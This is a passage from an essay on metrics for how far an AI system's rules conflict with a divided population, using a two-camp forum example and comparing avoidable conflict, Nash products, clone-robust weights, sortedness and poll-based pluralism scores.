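The effect is larger on the ten-camp forum. Suppose an assistant rotates evenly through ten mutually incompatible rulebooks that nobody wants. Its *D* is 1, the worst possible, but the two terms the formula subtracts are both 0.9, so its excess is only 0.2. An assistant that always uses one camp's rulebook satisfies ten members but has an excess of 0.9. Chiu and Chao make a similar criticism of a normalized version of the formula, which is close to zero when the habitats are very diverse, however much they differ from each other.

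Squared distances cause another difficulty. Hadjeres and Nielsen show that if members have positions on a line and conflict is the squared distance between them, their version of the formula depends only on the gap between the population's average position and the assistant's. With camps at 0 and 1, an assistant that always stays at 0.5 and one that jumps between 0 and 1 both have an excess of 0, although the first has a *D* of 0.25 and the second a *D* of 0.5.

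The excess is a reasonable measure when a researcher wants a language model to imitate survey respondents' answers, including their disagreements. Benchmarks that compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's answers measure this kind of imitation. A forum's members, however, want an assistant whose rules they can accept, rather than one that resembles them as a group.

### Avoidable conflict

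The other candidate for subtraction is the lowest system-to-people conflict that any available policy could reach:

avoidable conflict = *D* − (lowest *D* of any available policy)

Suppose the only available policies are strict rules, lenient rules and random deletion. The lowest possible *D* is then 0.5. An assistant that sides with either camp has no avoidable conflict, and neither does one that alternates between them. The hostile assistant has an avoidable conflict of 0.5. If somebody then invents the compromise, the lowest possible *D* drops to 0.2, and avoidable conflict rises to 0.3 for the first two assistants and 0.8 for the hostile one.

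Unlike the excess, avoidable conflict can't be negative as long as the list includes the system's current policy. An evaluator doesn't need to add mixtures of policies to the list, because the *D* of an assistant that alternates between policies is the average of their *D*s and so can't be lower than that of the best single policy.

The squared-distance example makes the difference between the two subtractions especially clear. There, *D* is the sum of three parts:

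*D* = (variance of the people's positions) + (variance of the system's positions) + (gap between the two averages)²

The assistant cannot change the people's variance. If every position on the line is available, the other two parts are exactly the avoidable conflict, because the assistant could remove both by staying at the people's average. The excess keeps only the part due to the gap between the averages, and doubles it, so it ignores the variance of an assistant whose position keeps changing.

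Avoidable conflict is also a fair measure of the assistant when the population changes. An assistant that uses one camp's rulebook has a *D* of 0.5 on the two-camp forum and 0.9 on the ten-camp forum. If the camps' rulebooks are the only options, its avoidable conflict is 0 on both. On a forum with 60 strict and 40 lenient members, an assistant that sides with the lenient members has an avoidable conflict of 0.2.

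The weak point is that a developer benefits from a short list of available policies, though restrictions can be legitimate. Halpern and colleagues' guarantee for one way of training language models compares the trained model only with models that have moved no further from the same starting model. Developers limit this movement for good reasons, including keeping the model's other abilities intact. But a score based on that comparison would leave out the complaints of users who would be better served by a model further away. An evaluator could reasonably report avoidable conflict twice, once for the policies the developer considers practical and once for every policy anyone has proposed.

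### Offering two policies instead of one

So far the assistant has had one policy for everybody. If it could offer a choice of policies, the lowest possible conflict would fall. For rankings, the polarization index of Faliszewski and colleagues measures the gain from a second policy, and we can express that gain in terms of *D*.

Suppose the assistant's policy is a ranking of responses to rude posts, and its conflict with a member is the share of response pairs that the two order differently. The lowest *D* that one policy can reach is then the members' total distance to the best single ranking, divided by the number of members and the number of pairs. The distance to the best two rankings gives the lowest *D* for two policies in the same way.

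On the earlier forum, where groups of 50, 30 and 20 members held three different rankings, the lowest *D* is 0.3 with one policy and 0.1 with two. The gain of 0.2 is half the polarization index of 0.4.

Businesses face the same calculation when they decide how many versions of a product to sell. *Data-Driven Solution Portfolios* (2024) traces the general form, called a segmentation problem, to Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan, who took it from market research. The problem is to divide many customers with different costs into segments and choose a solution for each segment to minimize the total cost.

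The idea also works without rankings. If the only policies are the camps' own rulebooks, adding a second rulebook lowers the smallest possible *D* from 0.5 to 0 on the two-camp forum, but only from 0.9 to 0.8 on the ten-camp forum. The owner of the ten-camp forum would need ten rulebooks to reach 0. A second policy could therefore remove more conflict on the two-camp forum, even though the ten-camp forum has more conflict overall.

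An owner needs the whole series of distances to decide how many versions to offer. *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* (2025) recommends something like this for comparing elections. It lists the average distance per voter for one ranking, two rankings and so on, rather than combining the distances into one diversity index, which requires somewhat arbitrary weights. For the forum with groups of 50, 30 and 20, the averages are 0.9, 0.3 and 0 swaps, so the second policy reduces the average distance by 0.6 swaps and the third by 0.3.

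### Customizable systems

Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to build language models with more than one policy. Developers usually sort annotators into clusters, by demographics or by patterns in their choices, and train a separate reward model for each cluster. They can then give each user the best-matching policy, show several answers side by side, combine the views into a consensus statement, or pick a policy at random for each answer.

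These options affect the measures above differently. Matching each user with a policy can lower *D* to the level that two or more policies allow. A consensus statement is an attempt at the compromise assistant. Picking at random produces the alternating assistant, which can bring the excess to 0 but leaves *D* at 0.5 on the two-camp forum. Halpern and colleagues point out that random picks keep a model from recycling the same few answers, which is particularly useful in creative work. That seems right, and a low excess is worth having there. Random picks suit a novelist who wants varied plot ideas better than a forum member who wants to know which posts are allowed.

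A provider may not need a separate model for each user. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) represents each user's preferences as weights on a few qualities, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. A model trained for one set of weights is often nearly the best for many similar sets. The paper's method, PALM, lays a grid over all possible weights, trains a new model only where the existing ones can't be shown to be good enough, and removes models that the others make redundant. The resulting portfolio contains a near-optimal model for every possible set of weights. It generally came closer to the optimum than portfolios of the same size whose models were trained for evenly spaced or random weights.

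The maximum size of the portfolio doesn't depend on the number of users, but it grows quickly with the number of qualities. If each user's model must achieve at least 80% of the best possible value, minus a fixed error, and the grid's finest step is 0.01, the upper limit is about 560 models for two qualities and 230,000 for three. The pruning step is meant to keep the portfolio far below these limits, but the guarantee alone doesn't ensure that it will be small.

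Users also have to find the right model. Kim and colleagues note that someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may still dislike the model trained with those weights. They suggest letting people compare a few presets instead. An evaluator should then measure each user's conflict with the preset they chose, which may be higher than with the best one available.

Halpern and colleagues mention that customization may narrow the information people see and reinforce the views they already hold, and that some researchers therefore want to limit it. *D* can't detect these effects, because the conflict between a personalized assistant and its user falls if the assistant gradually makes the user's opinions more like its own.

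When a decision binds everyone, only one policy may be possible. The forum can't both ban a person and not ban them. The gain from a second policy and the low *D* that comes with it are then hypothetical. An assistant that always sides with the strict camp has an avoidable conflict of 0.5 if members could each have their own settings, and 0 if one camp's rules must apply to all. A high polarization index means that a second setting would help many people in the first case, and that much of the conflict will remain in the second unless the members split into two forums.

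### Should members of large groups count for more?

*D* gives every member equal weight, whereas the Esteban–Ray index gives more weight to people in large groups. Since that index predicts some kinds of conflict better than fractionalization does, it might seem natural to carry the weighting over to the assistant's score:

weighted conflict = sum of (group's share)^(1 + *a*) × (conflict between the system and the group), over all groups

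With *a* = 0, this is *D*. Suppose 60 members want fully lenient rules, at position 0, and 40 want fully strict ones, at position 1. Conflict is the squared distance between the assistant's position and the member's. With *a* = 0, the best position for the assistant is 0.40, the average of the members' positions. With *a* = 1, it is 0.31, which is closer to the larger group.

The shift happens because each lenient member now has 1.5 times the weight of each strict member. Moving the assistant from 0.40 to 0.31 lowers its conflict with a lenient member from 0.16 to 0.09 and raises its conflict with a strict member from 0.36 to 0.48. The larger camp already had more influence at *a* = 0 because it has more members, and the exponent weights it by its size a second time. At *a* = 1.9, about the highest value the axioms allow for squared distance, the best position is 0.24.

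The weighting also depends heavily on what counts as a group. Suppose the 40 strict members want four slightly different versions of the strict rules, with ten supporters each, at positions between 0.94 and 1. With *a* = 0, the best position for the assistant hardly changes, from 0.40 to 0.39. With *a* = 1, it drops from 0.31 to about 0.10. The strict camp would lose most of its influence because of minor differences in wording, and members would soon learn to submit identical statements.

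The axioms for polarization do not justify this. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol's *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization* shows that with squared distance, *a* = 0 violates only Axiom 1, which concerns merging two small groups. That axiom makes sense for a measure of tension, but it is hard to see why an assistant should serve 40 people better because they have agreed on a common text.

A defender of the weighting could reply that it describes how strongly people react, not that members of large groups deserve more. If the owner mainly worries about an organized revolt, a large and united camp may well be more dangerous per member than a small one, and an assistant that leans towards it may keep the peace better. This is the best argument for the weighting, and it could justify using the weighted score to predict trouble. But that prediction would need its own evidence, because Esteban and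 Ray's model is about antagonism between groups of people, and the studies of civil war tested it on such groups. They don't show that people in large groups resent an AI system more than people in small groups do. And an owner who used the weighted score to choose the rules would be giving the smaller camp less than an equal say because it is less of a threat.

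## Combining scores across people, groups and issues

System-to-people conflict is an average, so on the two-camp forum it gives the same score to an assistant that always sides with one camp and an assistant that alternates between them. Other ways of combining people's scores can distinguish the two assistants.

### Three ways to combine people

These methods are easier to compare in terms of satisfaction, *s*, which is 1 minus the conflict value between the assistant's rules and a member's goal. For *n* members:

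average = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) ÷ *n*

worst-off = the smallest of *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ

Nash product = (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Some economists leave out the exponent in the Nash product. The exponent keeps the result between 0 and 1 and doesn't affect which policy ranks higher.

Suppose 60 members want strict rules, 40 want lenient ones, and the assistant can divide its time between the two. Average satisfaction is highest if the assistant always enforces strict rules. The worst-off member's satisfaction is highest if it splits its time equally. The Nash product is highest if it enforces strict rules 60% of the time, which matches the strict camp's share of the members.

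The usual objection to the average is that it ignores how satisfaction is spread. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, points out that, judged by the average, giving one person 101 and another 0 beats giving both 50. On the forum, the average would favor giving 60 members everything they want and the other 40 nothing.

The worst-off rule has the opposite fault. With 99 strict members and one lenient member, it requires an equal split, so 99 people give up half their satisfaction for one person. It also gives an assistant that satisfies 99 members the same score as one that satisfies nobody, because the worst-off member gets 0 in both cases. A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off members, then the third, and so on, but it still requires the equal split.

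The Nash product is a compromise between these two. With 99 strict members and one lenient member, it is highest when lenient rules apply 1% of the time. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but the Nash product is higher for the first response. The product's weakness is that a single 0 makes it 0. If the forum must pick one rulebook and keep it, somebody gets nothing under either, so both rulebooks score 0 no matter how many members each one satisfies.

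An evaluator can also average satisfaction within each group and report the lowest average, which is less sensitive to one unusual person. But the result depends on how people are grouped. Suppose the owner of the two-camp forum groups members by age, and every age group is half strict and half lenient. An assistant that always sides with the strict camp then gives every group an average of 0.5, so the score doesn't show that the lenient half of each group gets nothing.

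Both alternatives to the average need better data than developers usually collect. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per annotator can't distinguish people who are all indifferent from people who split evenly between strong, opposing preferences. Two comparisons per annotator can be enough under fairly mild conditions.

### Comparing one person's satisfaction with another's

All this assumes that 0.5 for one member means something similar to 0.5 for another. Kenneth Arrow denied that such comparisons make sense. He wrote in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, 2024). His impossibility theorem therefore uses only each person's ranking. John Harsanyi replied in 1955 that people's utilities are comparable and that society should add them up.

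Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds when we measure how strongly each person feels, if we can't compare those strengths between people. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) give a simple version in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. Without comparisons between people, no rule for ranking outcomes by well-being can both treat everyone alike and always favour a change that benefits everyone. They conclude that a reasonable rule has to allow such comparisons.

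According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, adding up welfare requires comparing people's gains and losses, while the worst-off rule requires comparing their levels of welfare. The Nash product requires neither, but the zero point on each person's scale must have a fixed meaning. For the forum with 60 strict and 40 lenient members, the next table shows how much time the assistant should spend on strict rules after an evaluator changes the lenient members' numbers.

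| Lenient members' satisfaction | Average | Worst-off | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 100% | 50% | 60% |
| All numbers doubled | 0% | 67% | 60% |
| 0.5 added to all numbers | 100% | 75% | 90% |

Doubling the lenient members' scores might be right if they cared twice as much about the rules, and adding 0.5 might be right if they enjoyed the forum even under strict rules. Doubling doesn't change how the Nash product ranks the options, and adding 0.5 doesn't change how the average ranks them. An evaluator can therefore choose between the Nash product and the average partly by judging whether a group's scores are more likely to be multiplied or shifted by the wrong amount.

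Blackorby and Bossert report a theorem by Deschamps and Gevers that applies when an evaluator can compare both levels and gains of satisfaction across people. For three or more people, a few mild conditions leave only leximin and rules that rank by the sum except when sums are tied. The Nash product is excluded because its ranking can change when everyone's satisfaction rises by the same amount.

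Conflict values settle the comparison between people by convention, since a complete conflict counts as 1 for everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar approach, which matches up people's scales at their most and least preferred outcomes. This approach has trouble with people who have expensive tastes or who have adapted to bad conditions. For example, a member who has put up with insults for years and no longer hopes for better would count as satisfied.

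### Averaging across issues

Suppose the forum has ten problem areas. The score is 0.5 in one area and 0 in the other nine, where everybody agrees. The average is 0.05, so a developer could report near-perfect alignment even if members only ever argued about the one disputed area.

Kierans and colleagues chose the ordinary average partly because it gives each area equal importance and lets equal increases and decreases cancel out. But giving each area equal importance makes the score depend on how the evaluator divides up the issues. With one disputed area at 0.5 and one agreed area at 0, the average is 0.25. If the evaluator splits the disputed area into insults aimed at members, outsiders and public figures, and each scores 0.5, the average rises to 0.375. Splitting the agreed area instead would lower the average below 0.25.

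The contention model encourages splitting issues because each agent may have only one goal per area. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a person torn over eating a cookie has two areas, "consuming sugar" and "having the experience of eating a cookie". They propose using the person's weights to recombine the areas into a single judgment, but leave testing this to future work. An evaluator who didn't recombine them would count the cookie twice.

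Voting theory has a similar difficulty called the clone problem, in which adding a candidate almost identical to an existing one can change the winner under some voting rules. Endriss's theorem about divisive proposals used a related idea. When scores are combined across issues, an issue acts more like a voter than a candidate, so splitting one issue into three resembles giving one voter three ballots.

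*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) proposes a remedy for use in AI benchmarks and in questionnaires that match voters with parties. The evaluator first decides how similar the items are, then applies a formula that makes near-copies share weight. Among other things, the formula must give every item some weight, give near-copies nearly equal weights, and barely change the weights of dissimilar items when a near-copy is added. In the forum example, the agreed area would keep half the weight and the three kinds of insult would share the other half, which would return the average to 0.25.

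They also show that it is too strong to require, as seems natural, that a cluster's total weight stay almost the same whenever its members become near-copies. If items in symmetrical positions must also get equal weights, two near-copies can end up with very different weights. The method also doesn't determine how similar two issues are, so an evaluator who treats insults to members and insults to outsiders as different issues will get a different score from one who doesn't.

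Clone-proof weights don't prevent dilution either. Averaging one area that scores 0.5 with nine distinct areas of agreement still lowers the score to 0.05. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes a related problem with averages in machine learning, where different subsets of tasks give different results for how well models perform.

### Importance weights

In the contention model, weighting issues by how much people care about them can worsen dilution instead of reducing it, because the model still divides by the number of areas. If everybody gives the disputed area a weight of 1 and the nine agreed areas a weight of 0.1 each, the score is still 0.05. Dividing by the total weight, 1.9, instead of by 10 would give 0.26, which reflects what these members care about much better.

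A second problem is that the geometric mean leaves a conflict out of the score if either agent's weight is 0. Kierans and colleagues treat a weight of 0 as equivalent to having no goal. That is sensible for somebody who has thought about an issue and doesn't mind, but people also give no weight to things they have never heard of. Suppose the assistant passes members' private messages to advertisers without the members' knowledge. In a survey, most members might give message-sharing no weight because they don't know it happens. The score would then be lowest while members were unaware of the practice.

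Kierans and colleagues argue for the geometric mean partly on the grounds that extreme values affect it less than they affect the ordinary average. This is true of unusually high weights but not of weights near 0. If the other agent's weight is 1, raising a weight from 0 to 0.01 raises the geometric mean from 0 to 0.1. At the top of the scale, raising the mean by the same amount requires raising the weight from 0.81 to 1. The formula is therefore most sensitive to weights near 0, where the data are least reliable because few survey respondents can tell an importance of 0 from one of 0.01.

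The AI system's own weight is even harder to justify. A system can harm people through an issue it was not designed to consider, and a weight of 0 would erase its conflict with every member on that issue. Conflict between the system and people would be better scored using only the affected person's weight. The survey should also have separate answers for "I don't mind" and "I don't know". When people answer "I don't know", evaluators could explain the issue and ask again, or report the issue without weights.

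### Who loses repeatedly

Even with perfect weights, averages for separate issues can't show whether the same people keep losing. Suppose the forum's 100 members vote on ten issues, split 60 to 40 on each, and the assistant always follows the majority. Average conflict is 0.4 on every issue and overall. But the same 40 members may lose all ten votes, which leaves them little reason to stay, or every member may lose four votes and win six.

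To see the difference, an evaluator has to average each person's scores across issues before combining people. The worst-off member then has a satisfaction of 0 in the first forum and 0.6 in the second. Applying the worst-off rule to each issue first would give 0 for both forums, because each vote has at least one loser. The plain average is the same in either order, so it doesn't show whether the same people keep losing.

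Most voters can be on the losing side of most issues even when the majority wins every vote. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) gives an example with five voters and three issues. Two voters are in the majority on all three issues. Each of the other three is in the majority on only one, a different one for each voter. Every issue splits 60 to 40 and average conflict is again 0.4, but three of the five voters lose on two issues out of three. If someone proposed doing the opposite on every issue, those three would vote for it and win. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe first described this paradox.

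Fairly broad agreement rules out the paradox. It can't occur if the majorities average at least three-quarters of voters across the issues, and Baharav and colleagues prove a version of this rule for voters who weight the issues differently. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) credits Laffond and Lainé with showing that it also can't occur if every pair of voters disagrees on less than about 41% of the issues. An evaluator can check either condition before trusting issue-by-issue results.

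Political scientists use the term sorting for the tendency of people's positions on different issues to go together. Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre measure it in *Polarization as Probabilistic Dependence* with an index called sortedness. The index uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain we would be about a randomly chosen person's position. A 60–40 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits.

sortedness = 1 − (*H*(all) − *H*(max)) ÷ (*H*(sum) − *H*(max))

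*H*(all) is the entropy of people's complete sets of positions, *H*(max) is the highest entropy of any single issue, and *H*(sum) is the sum of the issues' entropies. Sortedness is 0 if knowing a person's positions on some issues doesn't help predict their positions on the others. It is 1 if the positions depend on each other as closely as possible, for example if one position is enough to predict all the rest.

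The table applies the index to ten issues that each split 60 to 40. The second row has ten groups of ten members. Each group loses on four consecutive issues, starting one issue later than the previous group.

| How members divide | Average conflict | Members' own losses | Sortedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 40 are always in the minority | 0.4 | 40% lose all ten, 60% lose none | 1 |
| Ten groups take turns | 0.4 | Everybody loses four | 0.73 |
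| Positions are unrelated | 0.4 | About 17% lose six or more | 0 |

Sortedness separates the first forum from the other two, but it doesn't measure how evenly losses are spread among members. Losses are most even in the second row, where sortedness is still high because a few votes predict much of a member's record. Counting each member's losses directly is a better way to find members who lose repeatedly.

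Sortedness is more useful as a warning, because it depends only on the people, not on what the assistant does. In the first forum, the owner could let the 60 decide six issues and the 40 decide four. Sortedness would still be 1 and average conflict would rise from 0.4 to 0.48, but no member would lose on more than six issues. Whether that is worth the extra conflict depends on how one combines people's scores. If members' positions on different issues were unrelated, the owner would have much less reason to do this.

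Thorburn and colleagues also prefer sortedness because reducing it doesn't require everybody to agree. In principle it can fall to 0 while the split on every issue stays the same. They cite studies that found civil war was less likely to break out where religion, class or region cut across ethnic lines. The Esteban–Ray index, applied to one issue at a time, doesn't measure whether divisions cut across each other. Thorburn and colleagues caution, however, that the sortedness index covers only the variables included in it.

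Sorting also complicates the remedy for clones. If an evaluator treated issues as similar when members divide on them in the same way, the ten issues on which the same 40 members always lose would count as copies of one issue. If we add one issue on which everyone agrees, the average would be 0.36 under equal weights but only 0.2 if the ten shared the weight of one. The 40 members would count for less because they lost consistently. Evaluators should therefore judge similarity by what the issues are about rather than by who disagrees about them.

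### One number or several

An evaluator could avoid many of these choices by publishing a profile of separate scores. For the forum, it might list the system-to-people conflict and avoidable conflict for each issue, the spread of members' personal averages, and sortedness. Readers could look at the bottom of the spread if they care most about the worst-off, or ignore the weights if they distrust them. A profile also makes some comparisons easy. If one assistant leaves every member at least as satisfied as another does, and some members more satisfied, it is better under the average and no worse under the other two rules. This comparison doesn't require weighing one person's satisfaction against another's.

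Such clear cases are rare in a divided population, which is the main argument for a single number. An owner choosing between two assistants will usually have to decide whether a gain for some members outweighs a loss for others, and a formula at least makes that judgment public. A regulator who required a certain alignment score, as Kierans and colleagues suggest, would also need a pass mark. A profile also lets developers choose which number to advertise, such as a good average for a system that fails the same 40 people every time, or a good fairness score for one that serves everybody equally badly.

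A single number seems defensible for a decision such as approving or replacing a system, if someone other than the developer fixes the formula, issues and weights before seeing any results. The profile should still accompany it, because the 40 members who lost every vote could not otherwise show that the score had left them out.

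## Metrics that compare a model's answers with the spread of human answers

Researchers who study whose opinions a language model expresses mostly use a simpler method than the indices above. They give the model questions from an opinion poll and compare its answers with the respondents' answers. If 60% of a forum's members want strict rules and 40% want lenient ones, a model that matches this distribution perfectly would answer "strict" 60% of the time and "lenient" 40%. A model can therefore get a perfect score even when people disagree, which isn't possible with a score that averages its agreement with each person.

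### Scoring a model against a poll

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. For each question, they recorded the probability a model assigned to each answer, left out refusals, and compared these probabilities with the answers of the whole sample and of 60 demographic groups.

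Their representativeness score uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one distribution of answers into another. Moving 10% of the answers one step along the scale adds 0.1 to the distance, and moving them two steps adds 0.2.

representativeness = average over questions of [1 − Wasserstein distance ÷ (number of answers − 1)]

The score runs from 0 to 1. It accounts for the order of the answers, so if everybody answers "a great deal", a model that outputs "a fair amount" scores higher than one that outputs "not at all".

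Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now very old. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the general population than any model was. Training on human feedback often made the match worse. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 0.661 with very conservative people and 0.721 with liberals, while ada, a small model without such training, scored 0.811 and 0.798. Text-davinci-003 scored lower partly because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer.

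In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries with 2,556 questions from two international surveys. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. The divergence is 0 bits if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they don't overlap. Their similarity score is 1 minus the square root of the divergence.

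The one model tested, from Anthropic, gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Its answers were also far more concentrated on a single option than people's were. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy. Jensen–Shannon scores are still used, for instance in *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares models with public opinion in Asia.

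### The two-camp forum

Suppose a poll offers the forum's members three ordered answers: strict rules, a compromise and lenient rules. Fifty members choose strict and fifty choose lenient.

| Assistant's answers | Representativeness | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Jensen–Shannon similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always strict | 0.5 | 0.31 bits | 0.44 |
| Strict half the time, lenient half the time | 1 | 0 bits | 1 |
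| Always the compromise | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 |

The assistant that alternates gets a perfect score on every measure, and also on the excess form of the conflict score, even though it fails each member half the time. The compromise gets the worst possible Jensen–Shannon score because no member ticked that answer, and the formula doesn't account for its position between the two answers they did tick.

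If conflict is measured as distance along the answer scale, the representativeness of an assistant that never varies its answer is 1 − *D*, where *D* is the system-to-people conflict. The compromise then has a conflict of 0.5 with each camp and scores no better than strict rules. If both camps were happy to accept the compromise, their conflict with it would be much lower, but a poll that records only people's favourite answers doesn't measure this.

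### What newer models score

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, show that a model's representativeness score depends heavily on how researchers obtain its answers. One method is to measure the probability the model assigns to each answer, as in the 2023 studies. Another is to ask the model to state what percentage of people would choose each answer. They tried both methods with three open-weight models, telling each model to respond as a typical member of one of 66 countries and regions. Representativeness was between 0.765 and 0.804 with the first method and between 0.843 and 0.875 with the second.

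The written percentages reflect the information a model has about a population, while the probabilities determine how it answers. The two methods gave different top answers on 37% of the questions. A model could correctly write that most forum members want lenient rules and still answer "strict" every time somebody asks. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap from earlier research, in which models that accurately described a group's opinions often failed to reproduce them when generating individual answers.

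Liu and colleagues propose mixing the two distributions. Across six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the mixture's top answer matched the model's behaviour 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the written percentages alone. The average distance from human answers rose only from 28.8% to 33.8%. Mixing makes the score a better description of the model, but it doesn't change the answers users get.

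High scores can also come from hedging. When no country was specified, Mongolia was the second-closest match to one model's written percentages among 66 countries and regions, although the model had been trained on almost no Mongolian text. Both the model's percentages and Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly over the options. On a forum that splits 60 to 40, a model that always writes "50–50" gets a representativeness of 0.9, even though it uses no information about the members.

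Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, correct for this by giving even guessing a score of 0:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people ÷ even guess's distance from people)

The distance here is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. On the 60–40 forum, a guess of 55–45 scores 50 and "always strict" scores −300. If people split exactly evenly, the formula divides by zero, so Hu and colleagues replace the denominator with its average over the whole dataset.

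One study tested how well 45 models predicted the spread of human answers in 20 datasets, ranging from moral dilemmas to economic games. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 out of 100. Most scored below 20, and ten did worse than a guess that people split evenly across the options. Newer models may well do better, since scores rose with model size and were closely related to results on a test of knowledge and reasoning. But training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where people largely agreed and worsened them on questions that divided people, where matching the spread of answers matters most.

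### Three kinds of pluralism

A distributional match is only one way for a model to deal with disagreement. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.
- A steerably pluralistic model faithfully adopts a particular perspective when asked to.
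- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

On the forum, an assistant with Overton pluralism could explain both camps' arguments, one with steerable pluralism could argue for whichever camp the user names, and one with distributional pluralism could answer "strict" half the time. Wu and Bodhwani sorted recent research by these aims and found 18 uses of distributional pluralism, 16 of steerable and four of Overton.

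*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a model's responses cover the reasonable views on a question. In the study, 1,208 Americans each wrote down their views on three questions from a pool of 60, voted on each other's statements, and rated how well the responses of eight models represented their own view. The researchers used the votes to group participants by viewpoint and counted a viewpoint as covered if its holders gave the response an average rating of at least 4 out of 5.

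coverage = number of viewpoints covered ÷ number of viewpoints

The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.169, and combining the best of all eight models' responses would have scored 0.687. Counting viewpoints equally makes the result depend on how finely the researchers divide people, so they also weighted each viewpoint by its number of supporters. The average was then 0.48, below the 0.524 a model would get by satisfying only the largest group on every question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings within large groups may be noisier, which would make the threshold of 4 harder to reach.

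Covering more views isn't always an improvement. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that adding one group's perspective can lower another group's approval of the response, and that longer responses are harder to read. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models with better coverage tended to seem more politically slanted, but they compared only seven models, so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

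*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' free-form responses with claims made by a crowd, and finds that models cover fewer of those claims once the user reveals a belief. A test that uses only neutrally worded questions would not detect this drop.

**Adopting a view on request.** Prompting a model to answer like a member of a group can change its answers without bringing them closer to the group's real answers. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. It answered "morally unacceptable" 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when told to answer like someone from Russia. The figure among Russians was about 31%, so the error on this answer grew from about 30 percentage points to 43. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend measuring the distance to the group's real answers before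 and after steering, and including questions on which groups hardly differ, to detect false differences in the model's answers.

Newer models still have difficulty with this. In Hu and colleagues' tests, they had particular trouble imitating specific demographic groups, above all religious and ideological ones. Even when a model matches a group's answers, the factors behind its answers may differ from those behind people's. *XChoice* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the profiles of 4,307 Americans and asked how each person would divide up a day. It then estimated how much traits such as age, income and marital status influenced the answers, and compared these influences with those in real time-use data. For time spent working, Claude 3.7's pattern of influences had a similarity of 0.78 to the human one, where 1 means the same pattern. Qwen 2.5's similarity was negative for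 work, leisure and sleep.

The Wasserstein, Jensen–Shannon and SimBench scores all measure pluralism by how closely a model's shares of answers match the population's. A model can score well overall and still leave out a minority. In an example by Wu and Bodhwani, people choose three answers in shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The prediction misplaces only 10% of the answers, but it leaves out the smallest group entirely.

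*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* finds that alignment training leads models to write longer responses that combine what a model without that training would have said in several separate ones. A model that always picks "strict" in a poll matches a divided population poorly, but it might still usefully explain both sides in conversation. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* proposes measuring distributional pluralism in free-form text too, by checking which parts of the range of human responses a model's outputs cover.

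### Pairwise calibration

Polls cover only the questions their designers thought of, but developers collect people's choices between pairs of responses on almost any subject. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, apply the idea of matching shares to these choices. They train several reward models, which score responses for use in training, and give each a weight, rather than relying on a single model. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of reward models that score the first higher equals the share of people who prefer it.

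calibration error = average over pairs of (share of reward models − share of people)²

On the two-camp forum, a single reward model always scores the same camp's preferred rules higher, so its error on strict versus lenient rules is (1 − 0.5)², or 0.25. Two equally weighted reward models, one for each camp, have an error of 0.

Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, but a small set can be nearly calibrated. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed grows in proportion to 1 divided by the permitted error, regardless of the number of people. This is because, if each reward model copies one randomly chosen person, the expected error with *k* models is at most 1/(4*k*), so 25 models are enough for an expected error of 0.01.

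The experiments used sets of up to eight reward models on four datasets, with each model added to correct the error left by the earlier ones. Two to four models were enough to get a lower error than any single reward model could, and the gains tapered off at around six. One dataset used scores from other models in place of human annotators, so it is weaker evidence about human disagreement.

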